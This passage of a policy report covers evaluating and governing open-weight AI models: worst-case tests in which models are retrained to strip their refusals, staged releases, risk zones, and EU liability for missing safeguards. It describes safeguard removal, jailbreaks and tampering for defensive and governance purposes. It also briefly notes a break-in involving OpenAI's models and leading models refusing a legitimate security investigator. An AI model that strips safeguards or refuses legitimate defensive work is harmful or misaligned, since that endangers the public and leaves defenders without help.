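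Extra training easily cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero, and its general ability held up. The released model had scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it always refused. After the extra training, it scored above OpenAI's human expert baseline. A developer that tested only the released version would have missed this ability.

The retrained model still fell short of what OpenAI calls High capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI compared it with a non-refusing version of o3, a closed model rated below High. Wallace and colleagues found that the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

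The extra training barely changed the hacking results. The released model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and its score on professional-level problems rose by less than the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI would have learned almost nothing about hacking from a refusal score, because the model was limited by its skill at long tasks.

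OpenAI's second question was whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. The retrained model was generally the most capable open-weight model in the biology comparison, but on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the retrained model scored about three to five points above DeepSeek-R1 when both could browse the web. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

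The comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over other open models, because the researchers did not retrain those models in the same way. The tests could also have understated the risk, because the training data were fairly small, the tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. METR (2025), an outside review, assessed the testing method but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

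The scores are out of date because open-weight models have improved a great deal, but the method matters more now. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace, and that developers would then need new ways to prevent harmful retraining.

Few developers have tested their models this thoroughly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four practices for evaluating open weights and checked whether 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 followed them. One family followed all four, and most followed none.

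A worst-case test is also of limited use to an ordinary deployer. It estimates what a skilled attacker could get out of the weights, whereas a hospital needs to know how the model handles patients' questions in normal use and whether fine-tuning on clinical notes makes it less safe. Developers need both kinds of test because a good result on one cannot replace the other.

### Comparing a release with models people already have

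Thinking Machines, an AI company that also sells a fine-tuning service, used similar reasoning when it released its Inkling models in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of testing. The company ran its own tests on weapons, hacking and general misuse, including harmful and harmless requests in 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested the models before release, and one of them focused on conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. The company also retrained both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking.

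The retrained versions were comparable to existing open-weight models and gave no new help on the dangerous tasks. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. Besides capability scores, it considered whether Inkling would make an existing danger easier to exploit because it handles images and audio or is easy to customise. This was sensible because a convenient model can spread a capability that few people could use before.

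This kind of comparison measures marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to existing risk. It keeps a developer from withholding a useful model to prevent something anyone can already do. But the baseline rises with every release. OpenAI regarded a lead of three to five points over DeepSeek-R1 as a small advance. If ten developers in a row each released a model three points better than the last, the tenth would be 30 points above the starting point, though none would have reported a large step.

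Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. This means setting a limit on risk in advance and refusing to release weights that exceed it, even if a rival has already released something similar. A developer with such a limit may lose users to the rival without making anyone safer, but without one it has no clear point at which to stop. The advice works best if several developers adopt the same limit, but so far each sets its own.

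### Releasing weights in stages

A developer can also delay releasing the weights and first offer the model through its own service. Thinking Machines suggests starting with a small group of users, then opening a monitored service to everyone, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Between the last two steps, it suggests offering hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on their own data but the developer keeps the weights. The developer can then monitor use, maintain its safeguards and cut off anyone who abuses the service, controls it would lose if users could download the weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in recommending this step.

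Early access can help defenders more than it helps attackers. Security teams can look for weaknesses and fix them before the model is public, and researchers can study how easily its refusals can be removed. Monitoring during this stage is less informative about serious misuse, because people who intend it have a reason to wait for the weights, just as they now choose deployments without a filter. Seeing little serious misuse during the trial period is therefore weak evidence that the release is safe.

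Thinking Machines' own launch only partly followed the stages. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Inkling's full weights were on Hugging Face at launch, when the model also became available on Tinker. The company held back the weights of the lighter Inkling-Small until it had finished testing, and had released both models' weights by the end of the month. It justified releasing Inkling by comparing it with existing models, not with evidence from a long period of restricted use.

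GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was a harder case because Z.ai had specifically trained it to find security vulnerabilities. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai planned to widen access through its own service next, and then release the weights.

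Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on a test of developing working attacks. Z.ai therefore had a weaker basis than Thinking Machines for arguing that people could already download an equally capable model. Its stronger argument was that defenders needed the model. The company reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

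An incident the previous month supports that argument. Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, after safeguards on leading American models made them refuse. A filter that cannot tell an investigator from an intruder can leave the investigator with fewer tools. Open weights let both defenders and attackers work without needing permission.

Two weeks gives selected partners a head start, but many organisations take much longer to install a security update. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were out. Whatever the company did to strengthen its controls, the model could still be used in attacks, and the attacks on Firefox that Epoch AI reported in October used GLM-5.3. A delay is most useful if the developer ties it to a result, such as partners repairing the most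 serious flaws the model found, and extends it if they have not.

### A framework that lowers the bar for open release

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise that works on AI safety, published joint guidance for the most capable open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) starts from an earlier framework for AI models in general and identifies the measures that depend on the developer controlling access. These include identity checks, filters on a hosted service and oversight of where customers use a model. Developers can't rely on these measures once the weights are released, so the guidance shifts the safety work to pretraining and to hosting sites, deployers and the rest of society.

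The framework's most important proposal is that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. In a closed service, filters can reduce some of the danger. DeepSeek's filter, for example, stopped nearly all the unsafe answers that jailbreaks drew from R1. A developer deciding whether to publish weights has to plan for people running the model without such a filter, or tampering with it in ways that make it more dangerous.

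Tse and colleagues recommend judging the danger by a combination of where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. They measure capability by what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights with further training. Potential misusers range from ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks, to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. A skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else to use.

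The assessment puts a model in one of three zones. A green-zone model is acceptable even with its refusals removed, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, nobody can withdraw it, and the only measures left are those elsewhere in society.

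Most options in the yellow zone, such as access for approved researchers or use through the developer's own service, keep the weights out of general circulation, so the zone is closer to withholding a model than to releasing it openly. A yellow-zone model can move to a full open release only if its risk falls. Its capabilities will not shrink, but the risk can still fall if defenders repair their systems or laboratories improve their checks. Thinking Machines similarly suggests that a model held back today may be safe to release later.

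Tse and colleagues regard filtering the training data as one of the strongest protections available. They are more doubtful about training a finished model to forget, citing research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods. Like the UK AI Security Institute, they still value guard models, partly because these give deployers a starting point for their own protection.

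The framework's main weakness is that it gives no figure for how much lower the capability threshold should be. It leaves this to an overall judgement, so two developers could follow it faithfully and place the same model in different zones. Z.ai, the organisation of one of its authors, also has a direct interest in how models are classified, because the framework cites its GLM-5.3 release as a practical example of staged access. The zones would be more credible if an outside body had to agree with the classification.

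### Dividing the work between organisations

Older guidance deals more with who should do each task. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, held a workshop on open models with GitHub in April 2024. The nonprofit's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* divides 15 measures among four groups: developers, "adapters" who modify the weights, services that host models for download or use, and companies that build applications. The table lists six of the measures.

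| Task | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Filter the training data | Developer, supported by adapters |
| Test for safety and misuse | Developer, supported by adapters and application builders |
| Publish guidance and safety tools | Developer, supported by adapters |
| Add safeguards for a particular use | Adapters and application builders |
| Watch for misuse | Developer and application builders, supported by adapters and hosting services |
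| Act against users who break the rules | Hosting services and application builders |

Adapters and application builders, not the developer, are responsible for adding safeguards for a particular use. These safeguards include most of what the nurses' assistant and the children's tutor would need, such as filters and tests designed for their users. Partnership on AI concedes that adding them can be expensive for small organisations. It also cites studies suggesting that, with so many organisations involved, some responsibilities can end up with nobody.

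The US government's draft guidance divides the tasks similarly but concentrates on the developer. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is voluntary and is the second draft of AI 800-1, a document from the standards agency NIST. NIST added material on organisations other than developers in this version and invited comments until March 2025. Under the draft, deployers should start with the developer's information and then manage the risks specific to their own product. Platforms that let people use a model directly should put safeguards around it.

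Many hosts do less than that last recommendation calls for. Of the five hosting arrangements compared earlier, only Microsoft's two filtered open-weight models by default.

The draft is also more precise than most guidance about which version of a model to test. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a finished product. It advises evaluators to fine-tune the model to bring out its full ability, and to allow for any gap between their resources and an attacker's. Developers should have evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it. For an open-weight release, evidence from a hosted service with filters would not meet that standard, because people who run the weights themselves may not use those filters.

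The UK AI Security Institute ranks the measures by importance without assigning them to developers or deployers. Its researchers judged that the most important include filtering the training data to reduce the danger and auditing with full access to the model to measure it. The institute also describes worst-case tests with harmful fine-tuning as a crucial step before an open release. The rankings are the best guesses of its technical staff in August 2025, who acknowledge that later research could change them.

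### Where the advice conflicts

The table compares the main documents on two questions. Several of them describe more than one test, and the table lists the most demanding.

| Guidance | Version of the model to test | Who protects users outside the weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | Retrained for biology and hacking | Deployers, where they need more than the defaults |
| Partnership on AI | Retrained to misbehave | Adapters, application builders and hosting services |
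| U.S. AI Safety Institute | Without safeguards, and fine-tuned for full ability | Deployers and platforms |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fine-tuned for harm, with full access for auditors | Deployers, using tools that developers may supply |
| Thinking Machines | Retrained to comply with harmful requests | Organisations that defend their own systems |
| Tse and colleagues | Altered by any method a downstream user could apply | Hosting platforms and deployers |

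The second column shows wide agreement. By 2026, a developer that reports only how often its released model refuses is ignoring advice from two governments, a nonprofit and some of its competitors. The last column shows less agreement, partly because the documents focus on different harms. A deployer's filter can protect a child using a tutoring product, but not a company attacked by someone running the same weights elsewhere, which is why Thinking Machines puts more emphasis on repairing vulnerable systems.

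Guidance on safeguards differs most over input and output filters. Partnership on AI lists them among the "durable" safeguards that a developer can build into a model. The UK institute classes them as external tools that are trivial to disable, though this matters less when the deployer wants to keep the filter. Casper and colleagues leave filters out of their 16 research problems for open-weight safety because closed services also use them and attackers can easily remove them. That choice makes sense for research on tampering, but if funders applied it more widely, they would neglect the safeguard that deployers can most easily add.

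The documents also differ on how much developers should rely on data filtering. The UK institute and the Concordia AI framework put it near the top of their lists, whereas Thinking Machines calls it an open research question. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to support doubts about filtering. The company filtered the model's training data for hazardous biology and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had not had the same cut.

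But halving some datasets is much milder than the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, where the strong filter removed every document that matched its word list. A model that reads half as many biology texts can still learn most of the biology. The gpt-oss result is therefore good evidence against light filtering but weak evidence against thorough filtering. It does show that a developer should not claim credit for a filter without measuring what the model still knows, since "we filtered the data" can describe either approach.

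Release guidance varies in how much attention it gives to accidents. The US draft covers deliberate misuse and explicitly leaves out accidental harm to public safety. Partnership on AI asks policymakers to plan for recklessness as well as malice. Tse and colleagues count accidental damage from fine-tuning as a risk, and point out that a flaw in a popular base model can spread to many products at once.

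These differences affect what developers measure. OpenAI ran two extra investigations for gpt-oss, one on attackers and one comparing the model with existing ones. For a deployer who adds no safeguards, the relevant evidence is the model card's tests of default behaviour or, in the Inkling tests, the outside team's work on conversations with vulnerable users. Such results are much more useful when the developer states whether the test included a system prompt or a filter. The UK institute has drafted a checklist of questions for developers to answer with each open release. A short checklist is a good place to require that detail, since a small company is more likely to read one page than a technical report.

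## Who is responsible when a safeguard is missing

Most release guidance is voluntary. If nobody adds a filter and a user gets hurt, someone still has to decide who should have added it and who pays. The best arguments support holding each party responsible for the safeguards it controlled, and the developer also for what only a developer can do before release. EU law comes close to this for companies that sell products, but it is much less clear about free releases and about weights that a third party has altered.

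### Responsibility and control

Two cases help test the arguments. In the first, a company builds a product on an open-weight model without connecting a filter, and a customer gets a harmful answer. In the second, a stranger fine-tunes the weights to remove the refusals and publishes the modified model, and someone uses it to hurt another person.

Buytaert (2026), founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should be responsible for what it controls. Buytaert points out that publishing weights divides decisions that a closed service makes in one place. The developer controls the release, the site that distributes the weights controls security checks on uploaded files, the company that builds a product controls permissions, and users control whether to misuse it. Several of these parties can share responsibility for one incident,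 because each had a chance to prevent it.

Buytaert compares this to Drupal. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, and the Drupal project is not. The project is responsible for how it handles security flaws, which its security team keeps private until a fix is ready. The comparison works well for the company that omitted a filter, because that company chose the product, knows its users and could have added the filter. With some hosts, it could have done so by changing one setting.

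The comparison is less helpful in the second case. The stranger is plainly to blame but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, so the victim may have nobody to claim from. Buytaert accepts that for a dangerous enough model, the release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. Buytaert thinks a government should block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of moving access elsewhere. "Catastrophic" here means mass casualties or something comparable, so the test does not help with fraud, abuse or faulty products.

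### What a model cannot know

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, also look beyond the developer, but for a different reason. Whether an output does harm usually depends on facts that the model doesn't have. A phishing email can be an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page. The model writes the email without seeing the page, so the only way it could reliably refuse to help with phishing would be to refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners, have to be outside the model.

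Engineers in other fields already assess safety in context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather. People working on frontier AI usually assess a model apart from any application.

This reasoning supports making the company in the first case responsible, since it knows whether its users are nurses or children. But the argument still leaves the developer with more responsibility than the essay's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which they want models to refuse. And they think developers who profit from the good uses should morally bear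 some of the costs of misuse, though they see no legal tool to enforce this.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Later research on data filtering supports this view. If a model never learned a dangerous subject, safety on that subject does not depend on judging users' intentions, unless someone puts the missing information in the prompt.

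### What only the developer can prevent

One argument for holding developers responsible is that they choose to publish weights, cannot take them back, and know that some people will run them without a filter or remove the refusals. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that developers should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights. MacCarthy rejects the common objection that safeguards in open weights are pointless because anyone can remove them, arguing that people can also fine-tune away the safeguards of closed models and that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out.

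The comparison with closed models is weak because the developer of a closed model can screen fine-tuning jobs and close accounts. MacCarthy's conclusion still holds for accidents, since safeguards can prevent them even if users are able to remove those safeguards.

Cost is another reason to make the developer responsible. Under the "least cost avoider" principle, responsibility goes to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In a hypothetical case, 2,000 companies build products on one model, and each would have to spend $1,000 to stop it from encouraging self-harm. If the developer could train in the same refusal for $200,000, making the developer responsible would save $1.8 million and would also protect the customers of companies that did nothing. For rules that differ between products, responsibility would instead go to the companies, because the developer would have to learn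 about all 2,000 products.

The same principle can make hosts responsible, because they can see patterns across an account. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this principle when they propose requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

In the first case, the company should be responsible for the missing filter, and the developer for how the model behaves without added safeguards. The developer should have expected the omission, since most of the hosting arrangements compared earlier leave filters off by default.

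Tampering is just as foreseeable, but more refusal training would not stop the stranger in the second case. A developer that skipped worst-case tests and data filtering, or ignored bad test results, would be hard to defend if its model contributed to a disaster. One that did both and found little added danger has a good defence, even if someone later misuses an altered copy.

### Duties of a model's provider in the EU

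The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them. In the Act, a "provider" is whoever puts a model or system on the market, and a "deployer" is whoever uses a system. A company that sells an app built on someone else's weights is therefore the app's provider.

Duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* by the law firm Slaughter and May. Most of these duties concern documentation. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, says that providers must keep technical information up to date and tell companies that want to build on the model about its capabilities and limitations.

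Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that the licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Models licensed only for research or non-commercial use do not qualify, nor do models that the developer charges for. The exemption can leave an app company knowing less about an open-weight model than about a closed one, even though the company has to supply more safeguards for the open-weight model.

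Models with "systemic risk" cannot use the exemption, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes. The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so the exemption mainly benefits developers of smaller models.

A voluntary Code of Practice helps developers comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues report that it recommends core technical safety measures before release for both open and closed models. For open models, it emphasises safeguards built in before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because developers can hardly monitor the weights afterwards.

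Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below this threshold, according to its *General FAQ*. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Even above the threshold, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

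This threshold depends on how much further training a model receives, not on how dangerous the result is. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models, they used about 300 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training. That is roughly 1/1,800 of the original amount, and about 600 times too little to make an attacker the provider of the altered model. Someone who removes a model's refusals therefore takes on none of a model provider's duties.

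The threshold comes from Commission guidelines, which are not binding but guide enforcement. So far, the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office expects these discussions to intensify after August 2026, with formal powers available where voluntary compliance fails.

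### A ban that depends on missing safeguards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not market a system intended to generate such material. It also may not market a system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if the system foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material "without requiring significant technical modification".

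The regulation's explanatory text lists safeguards that act on the weights (data cleaning and refusal training) and safeguards that work around them (filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection). Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. When people find a way past them, the provider has to respond, but only with measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. The text gives open-source release as an example. In April, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had asked for this kind of protection for open-source providers that take reasonable precautions.

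A deployer, as the Act defines the term, breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A deployer may use a poorly protected system for lawful work, and does not break the ban if the system produces the material by accident. For these harms, the law therefore makes the provider responsible for supplying safeguards.

An app company that builds an image generator on open weights is the provider of that app, so it could breach the ban by leaving out a filter. A third party who publishes a system altered to make such images is also covered, because that is the system's intended purpose. It is less clear whether the original developer is covered, because the ban applies to "systems" and weights alone may not count as one. The mention of open-source releases, however, suggests that lawmakers did not mean to exclude weights altogether. It is also unclear how much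 technical modification is "significant". Tools can already remove a text model's refusals with one command, and a court might not consider a similar step for an image model significant.

Narayanan and Kapoor first listed intimate deepfakes among the things a model should refuse in any context, then corrected themselves because a model has no way to check whether the person shown has consented. They still think it worthwhile for a model to refuse all nude images. Under the regulation, a system intended for intimate images is expected to have a reliable way of collecting and proving consent, which the software around the model has to provide.

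Broader rules for "high-risk" systems will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The provider of a high-risk system will need a written agreement with its suppliers about the information, technical access and help they will give. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. It is unclear how a company that only downloaded the weights would get such an agreement, or whether a published licence would be enough.

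### Compensation for defective products

Fines under the AI Act do not compensate anyone who gets hurt. The main EU law on compensation is the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to a European Parliament summary. Member states have until that day to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

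The directive covers software whether people download it or use it online. The text Lexaris reproduces treats software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers. A manufacturer can be liable for damage caused by a defective product even if nobody was careless.

The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially, according to a summary by the IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model for free is therefore probably outside the directive. The position is much less certain for a large developer that gives the weights away but sells hosted access to the same model. Courts would have to decide whether those sales make the free download commercial.

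A company that builds free weights into a paid product cannot use this exclusion. It is the manufacturer of the whole product, including the weights. If the directive does not cover the developer of the weights, the company may be the only party a customer can claim against. This gives the company a strong reason to test the weights and add a filter.

The company could still argue that the directive doesn't cover bad advice. The directive doesn't treat information, such as the content of media files and e-books, as a product, and a chatbot's answer is arguably information too. The customer would reply that the defective product is the software that produced the answer. The customer's reading seems better, since the directive expressly covers AI systems, but no rule settles the point.

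### Federal review in the US and rules in China

The US government set up a voluntary safety review for AI models in 2026. MacCarthy reported in August that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy wants to include them and to ban models that fail, enforcing the ban through the sites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run the models. Such a ban would stop most businesses from using a failed model, but it would not stop someone who already had a copy.

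China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues note that the rules focus on matters such as content control, intellectual property and user rights. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, recommends that open-source developers and communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify security obligations. This cooperation would help establish who should do what, but it wouldn't determine who pays after an injury.

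### What a licence can shift

Developers can also try to assign responsibility through the licence, but most use licences that leave little room for this. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. These cannot restrict what people use a model for, because the standard definition of open source forbids such restrictions. Another 17.8% had custom licences with a use policy, and Google's Gemma models, which made up 3.4%, had a separate policy.

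The Responsible AI Licenses, a family of custom licences, let people modify a model but forbid certain harmful uses, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026). If a company accepts such a licence and breaks it, the developer may be able to end the licence or sue. A developer's terms can also change who has duties under the AI Act. According to LexBlog, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, the company that brings the model into the EU replaces the developer as its provider there.

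A licence cannot bind an injured customer who never agreed to it, and a stranger can ignore it. NTIA, a US government agency that studied open weights, notes that use restrictions can be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

### Restrictions that disappear

Use restrictions also tend to disappear from view as people modify models. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and traced which models came from which. Starting from 1,916 original models with visible use restrictions, they followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of modification, such as fine-tuning, merging or compression.

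The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about a third still show one after two steps and a fifth after three. Xu and colleagues also found that the public records were good enough to determine the status of 38% of models one step from the original. That share was above half at some of the next few steps, then fell to 9% at the seventh.

Open sharing does not always have this result. Among Python software packages studied for comparison, restrictive licence terms became less common over the first two steps but then roughly levelled off. Software packages list the packages they depend on in a machine-readable form, whereas a restriction on a model stays visible only if each new publisher repeats it.

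The study measures what people can find out from public records, not what the law requires. A restriction may still bind a company that has no practical way of discovering it. Restrictions also become harder to trace when models become products. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of moves from a model to an application dropped restrictive clauses.

Hugging Face could slow this loss. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, passing a parent model's licence on to its descendants made no difference when the rule covered fewer than half of the models with missing information. Requiring every model to declare a licence, and treating models of unknown origin as restricted, worked better. When that rule covered 75% of the models with missing information, public records remained useful for almost 20 steps on average, instead of seven. *Don't Trust the Label*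 (2026) advises rights holders who need others to comply to add contracts or controlled downloads, because labels alone are unreliable.

### One injury and five parties

Suppose a developer publishes weights for free under the MIT licence and also sells access to the model. A hobbyist fine-tunes the weights on household tips, accidentally weakening the safety training, and publishes the new version for free. A host runs that version and offers an optional filter. In January 2027, an app company in the EU launches a paid home-advice app on the host's service and leaves the filter off. A customer asks how to remove limescale, follows the app's advice to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, and inhales chlorine gas.

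| Party | What it controlled | Likely position in the EU | What no rule clearly settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Original training, tests and documentation | Provider of the model, perhaps exempt from some duties | Whether its free release counts as commercial |
| Hobbyist | Fine-tuning | Not a model provider, and probably outside the liability directive | Who answers for the weakened safety training |
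| Host | The version it ran and the filter's default setting | Bound by its contract with the app company | Whether the directive covers it |
| App company | Choice of model, system prompt, filter and testing | Manufacturer of the app, liable without fault if it is defective | Whether bad advice or a missing filter makes the app defective |
| Customer | Whether to follow the advice | Entitled to compensation if a defective product caused the injury | How to prove where the fault arose |

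The customer's best claim is against the app company, which is also the fairest result because the company chose the model, sold the advice and turned down an available filter. The company might then try to recover some of the money from the others. Its contract with the host will probably decide how much it can recover from the host. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that the directive also covers makers of components and providers of related services, but it is unclear whether a host that runs someone else's weights is either of these. The company has little chance of recovering anything from the developer, because the MIT licence disclaims liability.

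Proving where the fault arose is easier with open weights than with a closed service. An expert can test the customer's question on the original model, the fine-tuned version and the finished app, with and without the filter. If only the original model's answer includes a warning about chlorine gas, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. The app company should therefore keep a copy of the exact weights the host runs, along with its own system prompt and settings.

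The victim's position is much worse in the second case. Suppose a stranger removes a model's refusals and publishes the result for free, and someone uses it to plan a poisoning. The poisoner is guilty of a crime but may have no money to pay damages. The stranger is probably outside the liability directive and has no duties as a model provider. The ban on abusive images does not apply to poisoning. The victim might still sue the original developer for negligence under national law. A court would judge whether the developer took reasonable care before release, and the developer's worst-case tests and data filtering would be important evidence.
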